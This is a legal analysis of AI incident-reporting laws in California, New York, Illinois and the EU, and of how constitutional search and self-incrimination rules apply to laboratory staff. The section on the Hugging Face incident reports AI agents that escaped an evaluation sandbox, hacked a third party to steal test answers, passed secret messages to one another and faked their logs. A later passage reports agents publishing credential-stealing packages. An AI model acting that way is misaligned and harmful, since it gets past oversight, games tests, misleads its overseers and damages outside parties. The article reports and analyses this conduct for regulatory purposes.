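# Legal Status of Incident Disclosures That AI Laboratory Staff Are Compelled to Make to Regulators

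## Which AI incidents must be reported, and who owes the report

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to notify a public authority of certain serious incidents involving those models. California's law took effect in January 2026. The European Commission has had power to enforce the European Union's rules since August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The duty to report falls on the company, but the company relies on its staff for the facts. A report therefore usually begins with someone asking an engineer what happened, and the engineer can rarely refuse without risking their job.

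In the United States, constitutional limits such as the ban on unreasonable searches bind the government but not private employers. Those limits could still apply to an employee who gathers evidence for a report required by statute if the employee counts as a state agent, meaning a private person whose acts the law treats as the government's own.

A company will often want to keep its internal findings from prosecutors and from people who sue it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, so a company can normally withhold what an engineer told its lawyer about a failure. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a court can still make the engineer testify about what the model did. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. It is weaker than privilege, since an opponent who shows enough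 need can sometimes obtain the material. A company can waive either protection by disclosing the protected material or by relying on it to defend itself.

### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations or has started to. Heavier duties fall on a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large or not, a frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The act recognizes four kinds:

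- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

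A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

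An incident normally becomes reportable only after someone has been harmed, and deception is the one exception. The rest of the act is also mainly about disclosure. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no safety standards of its own and only requires developers to explain how, if at all, they deal with catastrophic risks.

The developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours and must report to an appropriate authority, which may be a police force. The act does not define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which advises general counsel (GCs, companies' chief lawyers), lists the word among the terms that a company should define for itself. If the 15 days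 start with an engineer's first suspicion, the company must use them to interview staff, work out what happened and decide whether it must report. If they start only when a lawyer or an executive concludes that the event qualifies, the company can interview staff before the 15 days begin.

Cal OES's reporting mechanism has to cover only four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but need not. The reasons the incident qualifies are the most delicate item for a company's lawyers, and a lawyer will probably draft them, because they apply a statutory definition to the facts. An engineer could supply the other three items, which are matters of fact.

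A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. The penalty section does not mention employees or smaller frontier developers, so smaller developers must report but do not face that penalty.

### What the California act does for staff

SB 53 puts its employee provisions in a separate part of the state's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code uses a slightly wider definition of "critical safety incident", which also covers general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold and the theft of model weights that damages property without injuring anyone.

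A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from disclosing information, or retaliate against one who does, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either of two things. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the other is a violation of the developer's duties under the act. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include Cal OES, the office that receives the company's own reports.

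None of this obliges an employee to disclose anything. The act uses "shall" for developers and "may" for employees, who may, for instance, use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Developers must give covered employees notice of their "rights and responsibilities", but that section creates no responsibilities for them. Members of the public, presumably including off-duty engineers, can also voluntarily report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

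Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the definition of covered employee as narrow. It leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address the risk of these incidents, although any of them might notice one. Labor Code section 1102.5, an older and more general statute, fills part of the gap. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that it protects any California employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency. The protection applies even when making such disclosures is part of the employee's job, as it would be for the people who write a company's incident reports.

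### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 but allows much less time to report incidents. Kodama and Chen give its deadline as 72 hours and its effective date as January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

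A September 2026 explainer from the broadcaster CNA found no U.S. federal system that generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous model behavior when they discover it. Ordinary business law does require disclosure of some incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data.

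Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, without undue delay. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show compliance another way.

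| Regime | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
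| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European and Californian regimes differ more in what a report must contain than in when it is due. Kodama and Chen note that a report under the Code must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events, and the corrective measures that the company has taken or recommends. The signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A company can probably meet California's requirement with a paragraph written by someone who was not involved in the incident. A root cause analysis requires the engineers' help, and often their candid views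 about what they or their colleagues got wrong. The European regime therefore puts more pressure on staff to speak and gives a regulator more of the company's internal analysis.

### The Hugging Face incident

These laws had their first prominent test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) exploited a software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that they were in effect trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, about 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI made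 the incident public on July 21, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California law. This is easy to accept for most of the definition of a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the forms a catastrophic risk can take, but there is no public evidence that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.

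The deception category is harder to dismiss. Agents that forge their own logs look much like a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring. The act excludes such conduct only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deceit. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply, but would still have to show that the conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk and that the model responsible was above the 10^26 threshold. No court appears to have interpreted the definition yet, so Snow's testimony, as an agency's reading, does not settle the matter.

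OpenAI did notify the EU. Whether EU law obliged it to is less clear, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows in some detail (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization). The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
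- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only part of the definition that plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the reporting duty does not cover the attack.

The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, although OpenAI has signed the Code. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because it sees the purpose of reporting as informing regulators about systemic risk.

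Another difficulty is that the AI Act essentially covers models on the EU market, while the main cause of the incident was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI treats Sol as the more natural trigger for the reporting duty. Once Sol brings the incident within the act, the relevant information covers the internal model too.

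In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and LawAI suggests that this may be partly because of doubt about the scope of the duty to report.

Although the incident fell below California's reporting threshold, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An incident that triggers no reporting duty in a jurisdiction can therefore still lead to a government demand for what the staff know.

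### Proposals to widen the duty

On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Among other things, the order requested a new definition of critical safety incident that includes loss-of-control events. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as the example.

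LawAI responded with draft amendments to SB 53. Its main proposal would make certain events reportable when they happen, whether or not harm follows: unauthorized access to weights that the developer has not released, a model's evasion of the controls placed on it, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and harm to critical infrastructure. An engineer can observe these events, whereas the present deception category requires a judgment about catastrophic risk that, LawAI argues, a developer cannot make with confidence. The amendments would also let Cal OES add categories by regulation, apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training, and require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

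The draft also contains a catch-all for near misses and for any other incident that, in the developer's opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this fair to developers because it depends on what they believe. But under this test, an engineer's message calling an event alarming would probably become evidence of whether the company broke the law.

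GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, likewise recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.

The official recommendations, released on November 18, would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, widen the range of reportable incidents, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California also proposed a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on December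 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. A 48-hour deadline would change how staff give their accounts, because a company would have to base its first report on accounts from whoever was on duty, before its lawyers had time to investigate much.

### How the law can make staff speak

Pressure on an individual employee can come from the employer, from a regulator, or from a law that names the employee personally.

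Staff ordinarily disclose because their employer orders them to. The company faces a penalty under SB 53, so it tells its engineers to explain what happened. An engineer who refuses risks discipline or dismissal, and the Labor Code provisions offer little help because they protect only employees who disclose information. Protection is similarly limited in Europe, where the Code's signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risk to the authorities.

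A regulator can also question staff directly under threat of legal sanction, typically in an investigation like the one Bonta opened. In California this power comes from general investigative statutes. Cal OES receives a short form under SB 53, which does not authorize it to require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. LawAI's amendments would considerably expand the office's powers by letting it compel records and testimony, including from staff who help fill in the form, and direct a developer to investigate specified questions.

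Finally, a law can oblige an individual to report, whatever the employer wants. Such a person is called a mandated reporter, like the American teachers and doctors who must report suspected child abuse. No AI law described here imposes such a duty on individuals. SB 53 binds frontier developers, Article 55 binds providers, and published accounts of the New York and Illinois statutes describe duties on developers. The proposals in LawAI's amendments, GovAI's brief, the November recommendations and the federal bill that CNA describes would also have companies report more. Where these proposals mention individual staff, they would protect those who speak or, in LawAI's case, give a regulator power to demand testimony.

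For now, the government compels AI laboratories to report incidents, and an engineer who contributes to a report does so on the employer's instructions. The government's pressure on the engineer is therefore indirect.

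## When a duty to report makes a private employee a state agent

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bans unreasonable searches and generally requires the police to get a warrant first. Suppose a laboratory suspects an engineer of copying model weights, and its security team searches the engineer's phone. If the team acted only for the company, prosecutors can use whatever it found, and the engineer's complaint falls under employment or privacy law. If the team acted as a state agent, the engineer can ask a criminal court to exclude the evidence. A customer can make the same argument if the company opened their conversations with a model.

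No court appears to have decided whether an AI incident law makes employees state agents by indirectly pressuring them to gather facts. Decisions about other industries suggest that a duty to report what a company already knows does not make its employees state agents, but that a duty to search for information might.

### From a ransacked office to railway drug tests

The rule that the Fourth Amendment does not cover private searches comes from a dispute between an employer and an employee. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company had dismissed an executive, J. C. McDowell, for alleged fraud. Its representatives took over his office, broke into his safes and desk, and later gave some of his papers to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep the papers because no official had taken part in the break-in. McDowell could sue the people who had stolen his papers, but he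 had no constitutional claim against the government.

The Supreme Court allows officers to repeat a private search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing material beyond what the private party found, as the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarizes the rule in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called in a federal drug agent, who could lawfully look again. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), by contrast, employees of a business opened some misdelivered boxes and saw from the labels that the films inside were pornographic, as an opinion on FindLaw recounts. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant, and the Court ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment.

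In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), officers investigating a murder visited the suspect's wife and asked whether he owned any guns. In their presence, she fetched four and handed them over along with some of his clothes. Considering all the circumstances, the Court held that she had not acted as an "instrument" or agent of the state, because the officers had neither coerced her nor directed her to search. A person can therefore answer official questions, and even volunteer evidence, without becoming a state agent.

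The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) is the most important decision for reporting laws because the pressure on the railroads came from a regulation. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's drug and alcohol testing rules, Subpart C required railroads to ensure that employees took blood and urine tests after certain major accidents, while Subpart D only allowed railroads to test employees who had broken certain safety rules.

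The Subpart C tests were easy to classify, since a railroad that tests because the law orders it to is an instrument of the government. The Court reached the same result for Subpart D, although a railroad could decline to use it. The government had done much more than stand aside:

- Its rules overrode state laws and collective bargaining agreements that might have prevented the tests.
- The agency had a right to receive the samples and results.
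- A railroad could not bargain away its authority to test.
- A railroad had to take an employee who refused a test off safety-sensitive work.

Although the Court found that the tests were government searches, it upheld them as reasonable without a warrant or any suspicion of the individual employee. Public safety was at stake, alcohol and drugs disappear from the blood within hours, and the staff worked in an industry that was already heavily regulated. The Constitution therefore applies when a private employer acts as a state agent, but the employer's search may still be lawful.

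### How the appeals courts apply the test

Under *Skinner*, whether a private party acts as a state agent depends on "the degree of the Government's participation in the private party's activities", according to a passage quoted in Lexipol's *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?* The appeals courts have made this more concrete by asking whether the government knew of the search and encouraged it or at least acquiesced in it, and whether the person searching meant to help law enforcement or to serve some purpose of their own. The Eighth Circuit has also asked whether the government requested the search, and the First Circuit how much control the government had over it.

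In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a suspicious case in the hope of a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him for earlier tips. The Ninth Circuit applied the test and treated him as a government agent. In *United States v. Cleaveland* (1994), an electricity company checked a customer's meter for power theft while police waited nearby. The same court considered the search private because the company had its own reason to look, even though the employee may have wanted to help the police.

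Most people who investigate an AI incident resemble the electricity worker. They want to know why a model misbehaved so that they can fix it, and their employer wants to limit its liability. The regulator usually learns of the investigation only when the report arrives. An engineer who also hopes the authorities will act would probably still be a private person.

### The closest analogy: reports of child abuse images

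The most extensive body of law on compulsory reporting by technology companies concerns child sexual abuse material. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires an online provider with actual knowledge of such material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The statute does not require providers to search for the material (§ 2258A(f)).

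The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) describes how Google finds the material it reports under this statute. After a trained reviewer views an image or video and classifies it as abuse material, Google converts the file into a "hash", a string of characters that acts as a digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload. When the software finds a match, it may send a report without anyone opening the user's file. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020.

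Defendants have argued for more than a decade that the duty to report makes this scanning a government search, and the appeals courts have consistently rejected the argument. *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026), an outline for defense lawyers, lists such decisions about Google, Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo. The two most often cited are *United States v. Cameron* (1st Cir. 2012) and *United States v. Stevenson* (8th Cir. 2013).

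In *Cameron*, Yahoo received an anonymous tip about images in an account, searched the account and reported what it found. The First Circuit saw no sign that the government had instigated or controlled the search, and federal law required Yahoo to report but not to search. *Stevenson* concerned AOL's automated scanning, and the defendant relied on *Skinner*. The Eighth Circuit replied that a reporting requirement by itself does not make a provider a government agent whenever it chooses to scan. The statute did not address whether or how AOL should scan, and it had none of the features that had turned the optional railway tests in *Skinner* into government searches.

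In *Cameron*, the First Circuit also held that Yahoo's reports were testimonial, meaning that they substituted for a witness's evidence at trial. Prosecutors could not use them without giving the defendant a chance to cross-examine the people who prepared them, and the court overturned some of the convictions. An employee who writes a compulsory report can thus remain a private person for search purposes and still have to defend the report in court.

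The recipient of a report can be a government body even when its author is private. In *United States v. Ackerman* (10th Cir. 2016), AOL's filter flagged one of four images attached to an email as child sexual abuse material, and AOL forwarded the whole message to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). An NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four images. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity because of its special statutory powers, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. In a 2025 case about the messaging service Kik, the Second Circuit agreed about NCMEC's status. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out…*, the court still refused to suppress Kik's reports and clarified that providers' independent efforts to remove such material from their platforms do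 not trigger Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

In 2025, the Tenth Circuit also held that neither the chat service Chatstep nor Microsoft, whose PhotoDNA tool Chatstep used, was a government agent. In early 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously found that Google was a private actor when it scanned a user's account, Courthouse News reported.

### Is the freedom not to search real?

These rulings depend on providers being free to choose whether to scan, and privacy advocates doubt that they are. The Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026) argued that the threat of fines and liability in practice obliges companies to scan. It did so in a brief supporting Michael Gasper, a Snapchat user whose case had come before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A provider that fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation and up to $1 million for each later one, and other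 laws may expose it to liability for hosting the material.

The argument's weakness is that the fines apply only when a provider fails to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) it knows about. A provider that never looks for CSAM does not gain the knowledge that triggers the duty, and even a large company can do this. Apple was sued for not scanning users' iCloud files with a detection tool such as its own NeuralHash. Goldman (2026), in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, notes that Apple had not breached the duty to report material that it never identified. The brief's point about other laws is stronger, because scanning would seem less voluntary if courts began to hold companies liable for not doing it.

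Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case, and the justices were due to consider the request on September 28, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). His petition also raises the question of whether an officer may, without a warrant, open a file that a company's software has flagged but nobody there has viewed. The appeals courts are divided. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits allow it when the file exactly matches one that a reviewer has already seen, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant. So even when the company is plainly a private party, the official who reads its report may be conducting a search.

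### AI laboratories under the present laws

AI companies already file these reports. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 75,000 in one reporting period, according to Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI company acted as a state agent in making one. The reporting statute may not cover chatbots, since it applies to electronic communication and remote computing services. In an affidavit seeking data from OpenAI, a Homeland Security agent cited the federal law on stored communications, which governs the same kinds of service. Stanford CIS (2026) inferred that the agent thought this law applied to OpenAI. If the reporting statute does not cover OpenAI, the company reports voluntarily, and a defendant would find it even harder to argue that its staff are state agents.

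Like § 2258A, the reporting provisions of California's SB 53 do not require a developer to look for incidents. On the reasoning in *Stevenson*, an engineer who helps prepare the report is therefore a private person, not a state agent. The same should be true under New York's and Illinois's laws unless those laws or their regulations require searches.

Much of what an engineer does after an incident would not be a search, even if the engineer were a state agent. Telling a regulator what one remembers is not a search. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer who wrongly trusts a confidant to keep quiet. Reading the company's own logs of an internal test is also unlikely to invade anyone else's privacy. The Hugging Face incident arose from an internal evaluation that involved no customer, so OpenAI's engineers could reconstruct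 what the agents did without opening anyone's private messages.

An engineer's work is most likely to raise a Fourth Amendment problem in two situations. If a customer used a model to carry out a cyberattack, staff may have to read that customer's conversations. If someone inside the company stole weights or disabled monitoring, staff may have to search a colleague's messages or devices. Both are searches in the ordinary sense, but under present law they are probably private searches, because the company decides whether to conduct them.

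A company can also create a problem for the government by reporting too much. If it attaches thousands of customer conversations that no employee has read, the official who opens them may be conducting an unlawful warrantless search, as FBI agents did in *Walter v. United States* when they screened films that the private party who handed them over had not watched. A report that describes what staff found, and attaches only what they reviewed, avoids this problem.

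European law comes closer to requiring a search, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. But the Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to searches that foreign authorities order for their own purposes. LawAI notes that the act allows European regulators to share information with their American counterparts. A U.S. prosecutor could therefore receive evidence gathered under a European duty, and a defendant would probably have to show that American officials were involved in the search before the Fourth Amendment applied.

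### A duty to detect incidents

SB 53 leaves developers free not to look for incidents. That freedom keeps laboratory staff private actors in the eyes of the courts, but critics dislike it. LawAI observes that a large developer can limit what Cal OES learns about the risks of its internal models by assessing them less thoroughly. Its proposed amendments would require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, which is meant to discourage them from avoiding such checks. That duty would also remove the fact on which *Cameron* and *Stevenson* relied, because a developer could no longer say that it looked by choice.

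Whether *Skinner* would then apply depends on what the procedures require the developer to inspect. A law that requires a developer to watch its own models for signs of escape or tampering makes the developer inspect its own property, much like a law that requires an employer to install a camera over a furnace. The Fourth Amendment would become relevant only if the developer had to inspect something in which another person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, the test courts normally use to decide whether a search has taken place.

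The word "reasonable" leaves the choice of method to the developer, unlike the railway rules, which specified who had to give a sample and when. If a company chose to scan every employee's personal phone, that choice would be hard to attribute to the legislature. But the government would receive the results in incident reports, and the Court treated a similar arrangement under the railway rules as evidence of government action. A regulator might also publish guidance on what counts as reasonable, and if it told developers to monitor customers' conversations or employees' devices, the procedures would begin to resemble Subpart C.

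Banks offer a partial precedent for a duty to look. Federal law makes them monitor accounts for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. Customers have had little success challenging this, largely because the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that they have no protected interest in their bank's records. The precedent is less useful to an AI developer because the Court declined in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) to extend that reasoning to the location data that Google stores for its users. The majority compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company holds them. Conversations with a chatbot seem closer to emails than to bank statements.

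LawAI's proposal to let Cal OES direct a developer's investigations raises a more serious problem. If the office asked which employee had switched off a monitoring tool, and the security team searched a suspect's phone to find out, the government would have asked for the search and be waiting for the answer. That would satisfy both parts of the appeals courts' test and the Eighth Circuit's extra factor.

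| Rule | Must the company look? | Are those who look state agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway tests after major accidents | Yes | Yes |
| Optional railway tests | No, but the rules strongly favored testing | Yes |
| Abuse images, § 2258A | No | No, in the appeals court decisions so far |
| SB 53 at present | No | Probably not |
| LawAI's detection duty | Yes, by reasonable means | Arguably, where the procedures reach private data |
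| LawAI's directed investigations | Yes, on questions that the state chooses | Probably, where the investigation reaches private data |

A finding that laboratory staff were state agents would not by itself invalidate the law. California would argue, as the railroad agency did in *Skinner*, that public safety justifies searches without a warrant. However, some of the reasons in that case apply poorly to AI developers. Railway employees had lower expectations of privacy because their industry had long been closely regulated, and AI developers have no such history. Logs do not disappear from a server the way alcohol disappears from the blood, and LawAI would require developers to preserve evidence for five years. The railway rules also left supervisors almost no discretion, whereas a duty to use reasonable procedures leaves a great deal. The vagueness of that duty helps to keep the search private,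 but it would make the search harder to defend if a court attributed it to the state.

The purpose of the search would matter too. The Supreme Court has been much less willing to excuse the lack of a warrant when a search's immediate aim was to gather evidence for the police, as in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), which concerned a hospital's drug tests. Under SB 53, Cal OES and the Attorney General may already share incident reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A detection duty would be easier to defend if the law kept reports away from prosecutors, or at least required them to get a warrant before reading private material attached to a report.

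A legislature could avoid most of these problems by limiting the duty to a developer's own models, infrastructure and records. It could borrow from § 2258A(f) and state that developers need not monitor customers' private content or search employees' personal property. This limit would leave some incidents undiscovered, particularly attacks by outsiders who use a model through an ordinary account.

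### Who could object

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant must show that the search invaded their own privacy. Customers are the most likely to succeed. After *Chatrie*, storing data with a technology company does not by itself end the customer's privacy interest, and in the Fourth Circuit, neither do terms of service that allow the company to scan. In *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026), the Fourth Circuit compared files in a Google Drive account to papers in a filing cabinet. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), from a law firm that advises technology companies, stresses that users who agree to let the provider look have not thereby agreed to let the government look.

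Other judges disagree. Senior Judge Randolph, concurring in the D.C. Circuit's decision, thought Google's warnings about monitoring and reporting had left the defendant with no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Tenth Circuit found no such expectation in images a user had uploaded to a chatroom full of strangers. A customer who attacked a third party through a shared or public AI tool would face the same objection.

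Employees are in a weaker position than customers, at least for work equipment. They do keep some privacy at work. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed a union official to contest a search of an office he shared with colleagues. But in *United States v. Ziegler* (9th Cir. 2007), the Ninth Circuit allowed evidence from an employee's hard drive that his company's computer staff had copied at the FBI's prompting. The court accepted that he had a privacy interest in his locked office, but held that his employer could consent to a search of the computer it owned. A laboratory could likewise consent to a search of the laptops it provides to its engineers and owns, but ordinarily not to a search of their personal phones or private email accounts.

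The company usually has no grounds to object to a search it ordered of material that was its own or in its keeping. It can contest a government demand for its records, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to seek review before they hand over guest registers to police. That challenge concerns the demand itself, so it does not depend on whether the company's engineers were state agents.

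The company could use the state agent label in one situation, where a regulator secretly asked an engineer to copy files from the company's servers. The engineer would be searching the employer at the government's request, and the company could argue that the regulator needed a warrant. An engineer who copied the files without prompting and then took them to the Attorney General would be in the position of the company in *Burdeau*, and the government could generally use the files. Officials who deal with whistleblowers therefore have good reason to accept what they bring without asking them to collect more.

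### What remedy follows

A defendant who proves that a state agent carried out an unlawful search normally asks the court to suppress the evidence and anything the government discovered because of it. Courts do not always grant this request. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether a detective had needed a warrant to open Stephen Johnson's files, because the evidence was admissible either way. The detective had later sought a warrant without using what he had seen, and a magistrate judge had told him, perhaps wrongly, that he did not need one. The court held that he could rely on that advice in good faith.

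The blog post *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026) recounts the case of Nico Lowers. Google's software flagged 156 files, and an employee reviewed 31 of them. Police then opened at least three that nobody had reviewed. Their inquiries led them to Lowers in North Carolina, where he agreed to an interview and consented to a search of his phone. Lowers won the constitutional argument, but the Fourth Circuit considered the evidence from the interview and search too remote from the unlawful viewing to exclude.

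The first laboratory customer or employee to challenge an AI detection law might prove that it had turned company staff into state agents and still fail to get the evidence suppressed. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to suppress evidence that an officer had obtained by reasonably relying on a statute that a court later struck down. Later defendants would benefit more, since officers could no longer claim to have reasonably relied on the law.

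Courts seldom suppress illegally seized evidence outside criminal cases. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Supreme Court let the federal government use such evidence in a civil tax case. SB 53's penalties are civil, as is California's suit against OpenAI. A person whose phone or account was searched might instead sue for damages, arguing that the company had acted with the state's authority. A separate rule, the right not to incriminate oneself, governs suppression of an employee's own words, and the leading case is *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967).

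## Compelled statements and the right not to incriminate oneself

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. It does not protect companies or restrain private employers. This makes it awkward to apply to laboratory staff, who answer to a private company that must in turn answer to the government.

Suppose a researcher mistakenly leaves a test environment connected to the internet. An AI agent escapes and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. California's SB 53 probably requires a report because the developer has lost control of a model and someone has died, and the researcher knows the most about what went wrong. The Fifth Amendment protects the researcher's account only if the government compelled it, it could help prove that the researcher committed a crime, and it is testimonial, meaning that it communicates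 what the researcher knows or believes. A blood sample, for example, is not testimonial. The researcher must also normally claim the right, so someone who fills in an incident form without objecting usually cannot object later.

### The researcher's criminal exposure

SB 53 imposes only civil penalties, and only on companies. The risk of a civil penalty does not normally trigger the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government fine an oil operator after he reported his own spill, because the fine was civil.

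A prosecutor would therefore have to charge the researcher under general criminal law, which is poorly suited to honest mistakes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and this researcher never meant the agent to leave the test environment. An involuntary manslaughter charge is possible because a patient died, but in California it requires criminal negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. One wrong setting would probably not meet that standard, but ignoring repeated warnings that the agent was attacking a hospital might.

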